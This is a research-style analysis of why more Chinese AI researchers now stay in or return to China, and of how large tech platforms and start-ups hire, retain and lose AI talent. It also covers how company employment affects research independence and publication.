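The main objection to the third explanation is that American barriers don't seem to have driven many Chinese researchers out. Simon cites National Science Foundation data showing that, from the early 2000s to the late 2010s, 85 to 95 per cent of Chinese science and engineering doctoral graduates were still in the United States at least five years later. Of those who graduated between 2017 and 2019, 83 per cent were there in 2023, after the prosecutions and the border closures. In Sheehan and Zhuang's smaller group of AI researchers, 87 of 100 had stayed.

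The long-run study by Shvadron and colleagues supports the same conclusion. About 10 per cent of the American-trained scientists in the study were publishing from another country after five years, and 25 per cent after fifteen. For mathematics, computer science and engineering together, the fifteen-year figure was roughly 30 per cent.

These rates have been stable for decades. The most recent five-year figure is for 2019 graduates, so it runs to 2024 and covers the main shocks except those of 2025. A mass departure of foreign scientists should be visible in it, but a smaller change among Chinese graduates would be easy to miss in the overall rate. If they were 15 per cent of all graduates and the share leaving within five years rose from 10 to 17 per cent, the overall rate would rise by only about one point.

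The foundation's figures do show a modest increase in departures among Chinese graduates, and that increase may have continued since. The Texas student told KrASIA that about 30 per cent of the AI researchers around them were returning to China. This is one person's impression, but it is about people graduating now, and none of these studies covers them.

Even a large increase in departures from America would have raised the stay rate only a little. As calculated earlier, if a tenth of the Chinese-origin authors who were in America in 2019 had returned to China, that would have accounted for only about six points of the 32-point rise.

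Barriers to arrival can have a much larger effect. Take 100 students who would otherwise have gone to America for a doctorate, ten of whom would later have returned. If visa rules and lost places keep 20 of them in China for graduate school, and 90 per cent of people trained in China stay there, the number who end up in China rises from ten to 26. To get the same result by making life in America less pleasant, the share who return would have to rise from 10 to 26 per cent. (Some students who can't get into America go to Singapore or Britain instead, which would make the first effect smaller.)

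The high American stay rates are good evidence that hostility has not pushed Chinese researchers out in large numbers, but they provide almost no evidence about students who never came. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that fewer talented researchers are coming from China, though they describe the data as limited and think many are choosing to stay in China.

It is hard to distinguish graduates who were kept from leaving by the barriers from those who didn't want to go. Visa refusals would undercount the first group because they leave out anyone who read about the revocations and applied only to Tsinghua. The 2020 order allows a better test because it should affect graduates of Harbin Institute of Technology much more than graduates of a similar university without defence ties. Many Chinese universities publish the share of their graduates who go abroad, and some break it down by country. If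 the share going to America fell much further at Harbin after 2020 than at the comparable university, the visa rules probably kept people in China who wanted to leave.

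## Which explanation fits the evidence

Better training at home, recruitment by Chinese companies and American barriers would each make more graduates stay in China, so we can't tell from the rise in the stay rate alone which mattered most. But the three explanations predict different things about when the rise happened, which graduates are in China, and whether graduates from other countries behaved the same way. On those points, better training at home looks like the largest cause. American barriers probably had their largest effect before 2022, and the Chinese job market has probably become more important since.

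### Most of the rise came before the boom

In Carnegie's figures, 20 points of the 32-point rise came before the end of 2022. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found nearly the same pattern, with about 70 per cent of the rise coming in the first three years.

Several popular explanations therefore rely on events too recent to account for most of the increase. DeepSeek's success, the pay packages of several million yuan, the visa policies of Trump's second term and China's own travel limits all date from 2024 or later. *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (Lang, Zhukov and colleagues, 2025), from the consultancy BCG, attributes the fall in AI specialists moving to America mainly to weak hiring by American technology companies and lower mobility worldwide. Its data start in September 2022, and most of the evidence for this theory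 dates from 2024 or later, so it could help to explain only the last dozen points.

The stay rate changes slowly because it includes older researchers who settled long ago, but a rough calculation suggests that this is not hiding a large shift in students' choices after 2022. The number of Chinese-origin authors at least tripled between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, so at least two-thirds of those in 2022 were newcomers. If the others still had the 2019 stay rate of 37 per cent, the newcomers' rate was about 67 per cent. The same method gives about 76 per cent for people who joined between 2022 and 2025. Many older authors will have stopped publishing at NeurIPS, which would bring the two figures down towards the overall rates of 57 and 69 per cent. With either set of figures, the larger rise came between 2019 and 2022.

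Most newcomers in 2022 would have chosen a graduate school between about 2016 and 2021, which counts against the idea that the recent pay boom caused most of the change. Chinese doctoral programmes were expanding in those years and America was becoming harder to enter, so we can't tell those two explanations apart by timing. Chinese employers could also have played a part, because a student in 2018 could already have stayed for the prospect of a job at Tencent or Baidu.

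### People who never left and people who came back

A researcher who earned both degrees in China and still works there fits all three explanations equally well. Returnees are more useful for telling the explanations apart, because they had already obtained a visa and a foreign degree. Neither a refused visa nor a lack of good doctoral programs at home can explain why they are in China now. They came back for work or family, or because they disliked conditions abroad.

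The Economist found that the return rate rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. In the earlier calculation, three-fifths of Chinese-origin authors now go to graduate school at home and 90 per cent of them stay. On the same assumptions, the 2019 return rate and a stay rate of about a third that year imply that roughly 28 per cent of authors had trained at home.

- If only the home-trained share had changed, from 28 to 60 per cent, the stay rate would have risen by 25 points. The higher return rate then adds 6.
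- If the return rate had changed first, it would have added nearly 12 points, and the shift to Chinese graduate schools 20.

The place of graduate study accounts for 20 to 25 percentage points, and returning accounts for 6 to 12. The calculation predicts a stay rate of 65 per cent in 2025, close to the 68 per cent The Economist measured.

The Economist's return rate of 28 per cent is compatible with the ten returnees among Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers, because it also covers recent graduates and people who studied in Britain or Singapore. Recent graduates are probably much more likely to return, so the Texas student's estimate of 30 per cent, which KrASIA reported, may have been about right.

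Some of the increase may only reflect American companies publishing less. But this would explain the whole increase only if about two-thirds of the graduates still abroad had disappeared from the sample.

Higher pay at AI companies can't be the only reason for returning, because scientists in other fields went back too. Stanford SCCEI reports that the number returning each year in chemistry, physics and the life sciences grew from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. ByteDance and Tencent hire few chemists, so government recruitment schemes and better laboratories probably did more to attract scientists in these fields. American suspicion of Chinese scientists also contributed. Another SCCEI brief describes a study of 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in America and then left. The researchers concluded that the China Initiative had accelerated departures.

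The people who never left clearly include strong researchers, not just those who failed to get a place abroad. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree. (Zegart and Johnston did find American affiliations, but they covered a much longer list of DeepSeek's authors.) The core R1 contributors were good enough that they could probably have gone abroad, so their staying is easier to explain by better training or jobs at home than by visa refusals.

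### India, South Korea and Europe

Indian graduates are a useful comparison because they had no home industry like China's and were not the target of the 2020 visa order or the China Initiative. Yet MacroPolo found that India's stay rate rose from almost nothing to a fifth, about as many percentage points as China's rose in the same three years. Some of China's early rise may therefore have causes common to both countries, such as the pandemic or the spread of AI research to more universities.

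The Indian sample is small. Going by the shares Sheehan and Zhuang give, only about 44 authors at American institutions in 2019 had earned their first degree in India. With a similar number in 2022, the true share staying in India could have been anywhere from under a tenth to nearly a third.

China and India have since diverged. *Talent in talent out*, a study of more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals by the European think tank interface, finds that the Chinese-trained share of the workforce outside China falls while the Indian-trained share abroad rises. Kankar (2026), in *The Country That Trains the World's AI Engineers*, cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that India had the largest net outflow of AI researchers of any country in 2025. Weak American hiring should have affected Indians as well, so it doesn't explain the difference well. The cause is more likely specific to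 China, but it could be either the home industry or the barriers.

South Korea shows that a country can keep most of its AI researchers even if the United States does not shut them out. Its stay rate in 2025 was eight percentage points above China's, and Korean students face nothing like the 2020 order. There is no comparable figure for 2019, so it is unclear whether the Korean rate has risen.

Students from richer countries have long been more willing to go home. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, reports in *Trends in U.S. Intention to Stay Rates* that more than 85 per cent of science and engineering doctoral graduates from China, India and Iran intended to stay in America, compared with about 75 per cent of those from the European Union and Canada, in data up to 2017. Iranians faced some of the strictest visa rules of any nationality and still wanted to stay, so strict rules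 don't necessarily drive out people who have already arrived. China may simply be moving from the Indian pattern towards the Korean one as its universities and companies improve, which would have happened to some extent under any American president.

### When America became less welcoming

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful study of American hostility to China. The researchers collected public CVs from ORCID, where academics list their education and jobs, for 129,223 people who started science and engineering doctorates around the world between 2008 and 2019. They inferred ethnicity from names and compared ethnically Chinese students with everyone else, before and after 2016, when hostility to China became a major theme of Trump's first campaign. This comparison cancels out anything that made American universities less attractive to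 all students equally.

The two groups had followed similar trends until then. Afterwards, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, a fall equal to 15 per cent of the sample average. Among those from the top tenth of universities, the fall was 5.7 points. Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities also became 3.6 points less likely to take their first job in the United States.

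Better Chinese universities could produce the same pattern, but Flynn and colleagues found no increase in these students' enrolment in China. Their enrolment in other English-speaking countries rose by 2.2 points, nearly two-thirds of the American loss. Enrolment in America also fell by 2.3 points among ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China, which better Chinese universities are unlikely to explain. This is strong evidence that hostility kept students out of America, but much weaker evidence that it kept them in China.

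Formal visa rules don't seem to have started the decline, which began two years before the 2018 limits. Refusal rates for Chinese students didn't jump in 2016 either. Flynn and colleagues obtained application records from two universities. Chinese applications for doctorates fell by about a third relative to others at the university in a Republican-leaning state, with no clear fall at the one in a Democratic-leaning state. Two universities are a small sample, but students apply to a university before they apply for a visa, so those who never applied can't have been responding to a refusal.

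In 2019, 56 per cent of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors were at American institutions. Losing 15 per cent of that group would mean losing about eight in every 100 Chinese-origin authors. If all eight had studied in China instead, and 90 per cent of them ended up there rather than 10 per cent, the AI stay rate would rise by almost 7 points. If nearly two-thirds of them had gone to countries such as Britain and Australia, it would rise by 2 or 3 points. The study covers all of science and engineering, and AI students may have behaved differently.

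It also ends before the 2020 order and the border closures. CSET estimated, with low confidence, that the order would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27 per cent of new Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. Actual refusals were fewer. The PIE News, a trade publication on international education, cites a Forbes report that consular officers refused 1,964 visas under the order in 2021, about a tenth of a normal year's intake. Refusals leave out people who never applied, so the true effect may lie between the two figures. Under the assumptions used earlier for the border closures, with everyone affected staying in China to study, the order would have added one to three percentage points to the stay rate by 2022. It could have added more by 2025, when many more authors had started graduate school under it.

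### The reasons people give

Family matters more in surveys than in any of the three explanations. For *Study of Chinese Graduate Students in the United States*, Himelfarb, Esipova and colleagues (2024) questioned 1,252 students, mostly in science and engineering, who were split fairly evenly between staying and returning. According to the Migration Policy Institute's *Amid Declining U.S. Enrollment, Many Chinese Students Cite Negative Experiences*, 41 per cent of those who planned to return gave family as the main reason, 23 per cent cited economic prospects in China and 21 per cent discrimination in America. Very few mentioned China's talent programmes.

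Family may be a sincere reason to return, but it doesn't by itself explain why far more Chinese students go back now than in 2010, because students had families then too. They may always have wanted to be near family, and better jobs in China may now make it easier to act on that wish. The early-career returnees whom The Economist interviewed (it doesn't say how many) described something like this. Some still thought America had the stronger research environment, or complained of long hours in China, but they said that the job market, interesting work and being near family outweighed those drawbacks.

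Students who reported discrimination on campus were 4.6 times as likely to plan to return, but this is hard to interpret because students who had already decided to leave may remember bad experiences more readily. Himelfarb and colleagues also consulted a Beijing think tank, the Center for China and Globalization, on their questions, and students who knew this may have been careful about what they wrote.

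Older evidence fits the training explanation well. CSET surveyed 254 people of all nationalities who had recently finished AI doctorates at leading American universities. Of these, 82 per cent gave quality of education as a top reason for choosing America, and 48 per cent gave future jobs. If Chinese students thought the same way, better doctorates at home would remove their main reason for leaving.

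Plans to return have also risen much faster than actual returns. In a 2025 LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students abroad, 59 per cent planned to return, up from 38 per cent a year earlier, according to Newser's *China's top tech minds are increasingly heading home*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The recruitment site Zhaopin found that the number of recent graduates who went back for work rose by only 12 per cent in 2025. In the 2024 survey, two-thirds of those who planned to return intended to apply first for permission to work in America, so some may not return for years, if at all.

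The gap between considering leaving and actually leaving is even wider among established scientists. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in America, and 61 per cent had considered leaving. Yet 87 of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 AI researchers stayed. Employers report a similar gap. Of the 40 senior recruiters BCG surveyed in May 2025, about two-thirds said foreign candidates at least sometimes raised American policy as a concern, but together the recruiters reported only a 1 per cent decline in their ability to attract those candidates.

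A bigger problem is that all these surveys cover people who went abroad. Most of the rise in the stay rate comes from people who didn't, and hardly anyone seems to have asked them why they stayed.

### How much weight each explanation can bear

The move to Chinese graduate schools can explain more of the rise than any other factor. It accounts for 20 to 25 points, though some students made that move because of visas or jobs. The explanations also depend on one another. A student who couldn't reach California in 2020 still needed somewhere good to study, and China had far fewer such places twenty years earlier. So it makes little sense to give each explanation a percentage and expect them to add up to 100.

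The barriers have the best causal evidence but probably a smaller effect. The highest estimates for hostility before 2020, the border closures and the 2020 order add up to about 17 points by 2022, nearly the whole rise up to then. That total counts some students twice and assumes that most of those deterred stayed in China, but Flynn and colleagues found that many went elsewhere. Five to ten points seems more realistic.

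The influence of Chinese employers is the hardest to assess. They account for some of the 6 to 12 points that come from returnees, as do family ties and American hostility. They may also have persuaded many students not to leave, but no study has measured this. Their influence has probably grown since 2022, and data from the next few conferences should show more clearly by how much.

Following one graduating class would help to separate the three explanations. Researchers could take everyone finishing a computing degree at ten Chinese universities in 2027, ask about their plans two years before graduation, and record where they applied, which offers they received at home and abroad, and what happened to their visas. It would support the training explanation if a student turned down Stanford for a doctorate at Tsinghua, and the employer explanation if the student turned it down for a job at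 ByteDance. If a student accepted Stanford's offer and then lost the visa, that would support the explanation based on barriers. Researchers would need to follow the class for about ten years, because many who leave come back late.

A sudden rule change that affected only some students would also help. Khan and Lundberg (2026), in *Permanent residency policy and skilled immigration*, studied a 2014 Swedish reform that gave doctoral students from outside the European Union an easier path to permanent residence, and compared them with European students. Comparing Harbin Institute of Technology with a similar university, as described earlier, would apply the same method to the 2020 order. It would still leave out the offers that graduates turned down, which Chinese universities don't publish.

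## How many graduates the large platforms hire and keep

Nobody seems to have followed a whole class of Chinese AI graduates into their first jobs, so it is hard to say how many of those who stay in China join a platform.

Four of the 14 students who graduated from Liu Zhiyuan's natural language processing laboratory at Tsinghua in 2026 joined ByteDance, the only large platform any of them went to. Six stayed in research, three joined the laboratory's spin-off companies, and one joined DeepSeek, according to China Newsweek.

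Even if these graduates were a random sample from all of China's strong AI laboratories, the true share joining platforms could be anywhere from about a tenth to more than half. The sample isn't random, because few laboratories have spin-offs that can offer jobs. The list is mainly evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that nearly everyone from a top laboratory ends up at a platform.

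The eight recent doctoral graduates of Tsinghua University's PACMAN group bring the total to 22. Seven of the 22 joined ByteDance, and none joined Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu. None of the six people who left PACMAN in 2022 and 2023 went to ByteDance, but this is very weak evidence of a trend because three had only master's degrees and two were postdocs.

### What universities and companies publish

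More than 700 of Tsinghua's doctoral graduates took academic jobs in 2026, according to *赴国防科技单位就业人数创新高，清华大学公布2026毕业生去向* (冯, 2026). The university had 2,149 doctoral graduates in 2022 and probably has more now, so this is perhaps a quarter to a third. Record numbers of graduates also went to defence companies and to energy and manufacturing. These figures cover every subject, and Tsinghua tends to publicise jobs that serve national priorities. Record hiring by defence companies also doesn't rule out record hiring by ByteDance.

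Conference data have the opposite weakness. They cover the right people but count students as members of their universities. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua and Peking University alone had 16 per cent of the 52,000 Chinese AI researchers in the count cited earlier, which probably overstates how many people build careers there.

ByteDance offered more than 5,000 graduate jobs for the class of 2026 and Alibaba more than 7,000, according to TechNode's *China's tech giants kick off 2026 grad hiring drive early* (2025). Over 60 per cent of Alibaba's openings were in AI, which is at least 4,200 jobs. That is nearly three times the number of people in China AI Atlas's 2025 doctoral cohort, so most of these jobs must go to people who won't do research. ByteDance's campaign for 2027 graduates includes jobs in sales and game design, according to 上观新闻's *字节跳动启动2027届校园招聘，持续加码AI人才* (2026). Its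 product vacancies grew by a fifth, and more than half of them involve AI products, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech giants widen AI talent hunt* (2026).

Growth in job adverts is an even weaker guide. On the networking site Maimai, AI postings in the first four months of 2026 were up 8.7 times on a year earlier, according to 每日经济新闻's *脉脉2026年春招报告* (2026). On Zhaopin, a general recruitment site, the AI industry's rise was 12.4 per cent in the second quarter. The periods differ slightly, but most of the gap must come from differences in the sites' users and in their definitions of an AI job.

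Ordinary graduates depend much more on small companies. In high-technology industries that the government favours, companies with fewer than 300 employees posted about 60 per cent of graduate vacancies between January and May 2026, according to Zhaopin figures in the Hangzhou newspaper 每日商报 (2026). Only a fifth of all the vacancies were for research and technical work, so the figures are weak evidence about people who publish at NeurIPS.

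The elite programmes give a very rough estimate of the share of new researchers who join the large platforms. Each big company takes a few dozen graduates on packages of 5 million yuan or more, according to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. If ByteDance fills its 100 places and four other companies take 50 people each, the total is 300, about a fifth of the Atlas cohort. That total includes some people without doctorates and leaves out researchers hired through ordinary recruitment. The one-third found in the two Tsinghua groups could therefore be roughly right for new doctoral graduates in general, though it could easily be wrong by half in either direction.

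### What platforms and start-ups hire for

Job adverts are better evidence of the kind of work each employer offers. In a June 2026 study, Wu and colleagues checked whether each of six companies was hiring in eight areas beyond general model-building.

| Company | Areas with openings | Areas without |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 8 | none |
| ByteDance (Seed) | 7 | cars |
| Z.ai | 6 | cars, wearable devices |
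| MiniMax | 4 | coding, robotics, cars, wearable devices |
| Moonshot | 3 | companion chat, robotics, science, cars, wearable devices |
| DeepSeek | 2 | robotics, science, cars, image and video generation, voice, wearable devices |

The two platforms work in the widest range of areas. Wu and colleagues attribute this to their existing supply chains and their freedom to make large, uncertain investments in research, while start-ups have to concentrate on software. Among these six companies, a new graduate who wants to work on wearable devices has to choose one of the two platforms, but one who wants to work on coding agents can choose almost any of the six. Z.ai's range is nearly as wide as the platforms', although its robotics work consists of two postings in a new research unit.

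The number of openings also varies a lot. DeepSeek had 47 of the 1,604 postings, about 3 per cent, so it probably has very few places for graduates, although one advert can cover several hires.

Engineers change employers easily partly because they can often join a rival without moving to another city. Of the adverts that gave a location, 93 per cent were for jobs in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, and 63 per cent listed Beijing.

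### Who left in 2026

The Chinese technology outlet Tech Planet (2026), in *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙*, counted more than 100 moves by people in senior AI posts over the previous year, across the platforms and six model start-ups. It calls the count incomplete. Some of these people may have left a start-up to join a platform, although ChinaTechNews described the moves in English as departures from leading internet companies.

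ByteDance's Seed division lost nearly 70 technical staff in about a year, and close to 30 of them went to Tencent. One of those 30, Feng Jiashi, had led Seed's basic research on vision and now runs a multimodal team at Tencent. Tech Planet repeated the figure of 70 in November, but KrASIA's *ByteDance's Seed team loses 70 staff* had reported it in April, so it mostly covers departures in 2025 and isn't evidence that they sped up during 2026.

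ByteDance doesn't publish the size of its Seed division, so the share of staff represented by the 70 departures is unknown. If Seed had 1,000 technical staff, it would have lost 7 per cent of them in a year, and if it had 2,000, 3.5 per cent. Neither rate would be unusual for a technology company. Allen, a recruiter at Bosi Talent whom Tech Planet interviewed, thinks ByteDance's losses stand out mainly because it employs so many AI staff. An employee told 智能涌现 that the company also protects itself against departures by keeping two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas.

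Allen considers DeepSeek and Moonshot more stable. He says DeepSeek's core staff almost never leave to start companies, and that the first did so only recently. However, *年薪千万不如估值百亿* (Wan Tiannan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 technical report marks ten of nearly 300 authors as having left, a little over 3 per cent. Some prominent staff have left DeepSeek, including Luo Fuli for Xiaomi, Wang Bingxuan for Tencent and Guo Daya for ByteDance. The ten left over an unknown period, so we can't compare the percentage directly with Seed's, but it gives some reason to doubt that DeepSeek keeps its staff much better than ByteDance does. For Moonshot, the only evidence is the recruiter's impression and signs that it attracts people from rivals.

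Some people leave Chinese companies for American ones. TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance's Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025) reports that Qiao Siyuan left Seed for Meta in 2025 and Jiang Lu left it for Apple. Both had worked at Google before ByteDance. Seed has American offices, so such a move needn't involve leaving China. Others leave industry. Liu Jing, who led post-training for Baidu's main model, joined Zhongguancun Academy, a research institute in Beijing.

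### What keeps people and what lets them go

Share options are the platforms' main way of keeping staff. Employees normally earn them over several years and lose any they haven't yet earned if they leave. ByteDance also offers Doubao shares, which only staff in AI-related businesses can get. These shares have a stated price and the company offers to buy them back, so they are easier to sell than most shares in a private company. Staff who hold them can also take more of their bonus in Doubao shares.

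Stock options are better at keeping employees from joining a rival than from starting a company, according to an investor who spoke to 智能涌现. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March 2026, and investors soon valued his new company at about $2 billion. A founder who kept a fifth of such a company would hold $400 million on paper, or roughly 270 years of a 10 million yuan annual salary. Most start-ups will never be worth that much, but someone who sees even a small chance of it won't stay for unvested options.

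Non-compete agreements should slow movement between rivals. Chinese law lets a company bar managers, senior technical staff and others who know its secrets from joining a competitor or starting a competing business for up to two years after they leave. The company must pay them monthly during that period. If the contract sets no amount, courts normally use 30 per cent of the person's average monthly pay over the previous year, which would be 75,000 yuan a month for a researcher earning 3 million yuan a year. California, where most leading American AI companies are based, enforces almost no such agreements.

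For an AI researcher, the lost time would probably hurt more than the lost pay, because two years is long enough to miss several generations of models. Yet nearly 30 people went from Seed to Tencent, a direct competitor, in about a year. Either many of them had no such agreement, or ByteDance chose not to enforce it. An agreement also can't stop people from describing their team's methods in job interviews before they leave. According to 智能涌现, some candidates do this, which may break their duty of confidentiality but is hard for the employer to prove.

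Reorganisations push people out. In March 2026 Tencent closed its ten-year-old AI Lab and moved some of the staff into the group that builds its Hunyuan models, according to TMTPost's *AI人事变阵* (2026). In July it merged its language and multimodal departments under Yao Shunyu. The merged department needed only one head, and by November Bo Liefeng, who had led the multimodal department, was preparing to leave. Pang Tianyu, a senior multimodal researcher, left that month after less than nine months at the company. Alibaba rearranged its AI teams several times in the first half of the year, and in August ByteDance added four departments to Seed's model team, according to TechNode.

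It is hard to tell how many departures these changes caused, because companies also reorganise after an important person leaves. Allen sees a longer-term problem in the platforms' flatter structures, which leave fewer management posts for ambitious staff.

Venture capital helps employees leave large platforms to start their own companies. Over 20 months, more than 30 new AI companies had founding members from ByteDance, according to 虎嗅's *FA眼中的AI人才战* (2026). Some investors approach people who still work there, then help them assemble a team and arrange the first funding before they resign. An employee of another large company told 智能涌现 that the company had listed a competitor's ten most important people and tried to hire each of them. If someone refused, the company encouraged them to start a business and offered to help find investors, since either outcome would weaken the competitor.

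Many of the best-known founders who left ByteDance were not model researchers. Qi Junyuan ran the desktop version of ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, and Chen Mian managed the commercial side of its video editor. 虎嗅 reports that core algorithm researchers are hard to lure away because they tend to be cautious and judge for themselves whether an idea is technically and commercially sound. The people who train ByteDance's models have therefore probably left in smaller numbers than the count of start-ups suggests.

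### How talent can be both concentrated and mobile

Recruiters and journalists give two accounts of this job market. In one, a few rich companies have hired most of the people who can build large models. In the other, those people change jobs so often that no company can keep them. The first account describes concentration, the share of researchers who work for the largest few employers at a given time, and the second describes turnover, the share who change employer in a year.

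Suppose 200 people in China can lead large training runs and four platforms employ 120 of them, or 60 per cent. If 20 people move from one platform to another in a year, turnover among the 200 is 10 per cent, but the platforms' share stays at 60 per cent. If those 20 join start-ups instead and nobody replaces them, turnover is the same but the platforms' share falls to 50 per cent.

The figure of 200 is an estimate from a headhunter who spoke to 智能涌现. A ByteDance recruiter said the company's 2024 list of target researchers had a few hundred names. According to the same article, each large company has 10 to 20 people earning more than 10 million yuan a year. Across the dozen or so companies that can still afford heavy pre-training, that would make 120 to 240 people. All of these figures are guesses by people in the same small industry, who may have heard them from each other, but they are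 consistent. How those people divide between platforms and start-ups is unknown, and the 60 per cent in the example is invented.

Researchers often change companies but remain concentrated in a few because training a competitive model is so expensive. By 2023 Chinese organisations had released 79 models with more than a billion parameters, according to 虎嗅网's *AI天才为什么回流大厂* (2026), and many of those were fairly cheap to make. A competitive model now needs tens of thousands of chips and years of funding. Even MiniMax, one of the surviving start-ups, was at one point spending $27.9 million a month. A researcher who leaves one of the dozen companies but still wants to train such a model in China has only about eleven others to choose from.

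According to 徐 (2026) in *AI人才3次大迁徙*, recruiters took staff mainly from Baidu at first, then from the model start-ups, then from Alibaba and others. In 2025, as several start-ups cut back on general-purpose models, some of their technical staff moved to ByteDance and Tencent, and Tencent has since recruited heavily from ByteDance. A few well-known founders also took platform jobs because they needed the resources. Sun Tianxiang, who led one of China's first public chatbots and then started a company, now heads foundation-model research at Baidu.

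After a doctorate at Peking University, Huang Wenhao joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, then the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute. He co-founded the start-up 01.AI in 2023 and moved to ByteDance in 2024, where he became head of model evaluation. He left in late 2026, possibly to start another company, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026).

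Researchers who change companies also take with them what they know about training models, including the mix of data, the order of the training stages and the many small tricks that make a run succeed. Zhou Chang worked on multimodal pre-training at Alibaba before joining ByteDance in 2024, and people in the industry credit him with helping ByteDance catch up in video generation. A researcher who had contributed to Z.ai's GLM-4.5 model later worked at Moonshot on coding agents, an area where Z.ai was strong. Such moves make it difficult for one company to stay ahead for long, even though the same few companies employ most of the people involved.

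The large-model workforce is concentrated in about a dozen companies, but several of them, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, are not platforms. Platforms can still gain a stake in the work of start-up researchers without hiring them. Tencent did this by investing $20 million in Lin Junyang's new company after he left Alibaba.

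## What company employment does to research independence

Large platforms may hire about a third of China's new AI doctoral graduates, and model start-ups hire more. People disagree about whether company jobs give researchers more or less freedom to choose questions, get the resources to study them and publish awkward results.

Some argue that companies narrow research because whoever owns the chips decides what people study. They say a company picks questions that could improve its products. It can stop a paper that would help a rival or embarrass its managers, and it pays so well that universities lose the people who would have taught students and checked the company's claims. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) made this case about AI research worldwide in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, and worried that public-interest alternatives to companies' AI tools would become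 scarce.

Those who think companies widen research reply that studying many of the best questions about large models takes more chips than a university can buy. A student who would once have waited years to run a big laboratory can now help train a large model at 24. Companies also publish papers and release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so outsiders benefit too. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond DeepSeek* that researchers at Chinese companies see open release as a way to gain credibility abroad, and that many think it keeps innovation going.

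### Who chooses the question

Companies tend to put their main models first, as Zhang Chi's team at ByteDance found. Performance reviews discourage permanent staff from risky work, so interns have the most freedom to explore, despite having the least job security. That freedom may be shrinking, since ByteDance no longer promises interns a free choice of topic.

Tencent closed its AI Lab in March 2026, after ten years of work on subjects as far from chatbots as the board game Go and drug discovery. Some of the lab's staff moved to the group that builds the Hunyuan models. One scientific argument for such mergers is that researchers can often test a new idea properly only in a full training run, which the model team controls. But a researcher whose idea won't improve the next Hunyuan model now has fewer places in Tencent to pursue it. Alibaba and ByteDance also reorganised their AI teams in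 2026, though it is less clear that long-term research suffered there.

Companies outside China also study a narrow range of subjects. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) compared the topics of AI papers worldwide and found that companies' research was less varied but more influential than universities'. Companies specialised in methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less research on the social effects of AI.

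Some of the narrowing of research in China comes from following American successes. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, an account of a visit to about ten companies in 2026, reports that DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, had tried several technologies, including self-driving cars. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, decided to hire language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular. Many professors changed subject at about the same time, although no employer told them to.

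The choice of company also matters. If more graduates chose start-ups over the large platforms, talent would be less concentrated, but the range of research questions might shrink because most start-ups hire for a narrower range of work.

### Who has the chips

Companies offer more computing power than universities. Yang Ling estimates that even a cheap experiment with a large model costs several million yuan, while a standard grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China is about 500,000 yuan over four years. An intern who gets a hundred chips from a company can study questions that the intern's professor can't.

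This gap exists everywhere. Ahmed and colleagues found that companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. American chip controls have probably widened it in China, because scarce chips tend to go to whoever can pay most. The controls also limit what companies can try. Meinhardt and colleagues report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each concentrate on a single flagship model because they have less computing power than Alibaba, which can support many models of different sizes.

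Academics who borrow computing power from ByteDance can do work they otherwise couldn't, but they also have a reason to heed the company's priorities and avoid annoying it. There is no evidence that anyone has softened a paper for this reason, but such softening would be hard to detect.

### Permission to publish

Chinese AI companies publish a lot, and they let interns such as Zhou Tianming publish too. DeepSeek submitted its R1 model to peer review at *Nature*, which published the paper in September 2025. Few American companies have done anything similar with a leading model.

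Companies have good commercial reasons to release their models openly. One Moonshot researcher told the visitors in Lingua Sinica that without open-source release "no-one knows who we are". Graham Webster, a co-author of the Stanford brief by Meinhardt and colleagues, writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press) that start-ups learned from DeepSeek's fame how much open release helps them find investors and staff. Competition also encourages open release. Baidu's chief executive used to praise closed models, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025.

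Researchers can publish largely because publishing suits their employers, and that could change. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had started delaying some generative AI papers by six months to protect its lead. Chinese companies may do the same if they catch up. In July 2026, Moonshot, which Alibaba backs, still let anyone download its new model, Kimi K3. According to AKE Group's risk briefing *China* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, which puts it very close to the frontier. Alibaba has been more selective, and in 2025 it did not release the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max.

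Nobody outside these companies knows how many papers managers stop, because Chinese companies don't publish their approval rules and a count of published papers includes only those that were approved. Open weights also give scientists only part of what they would want. Meinhardt and colleagues note that developers rarely release the training data and code, without which outsiders can test a model but can't check how it came to behave as it does.

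### Room to criticise

Employees who want to criticise their own company have little protection. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had built one of its Pangu models on Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied. Someone who claimed to work at the lab then anonymously posted a long account accusing colleagues of copying. Nobody has confirmed who wrote it or whether it was true, but the writer evidently thought it unsafe to sign.

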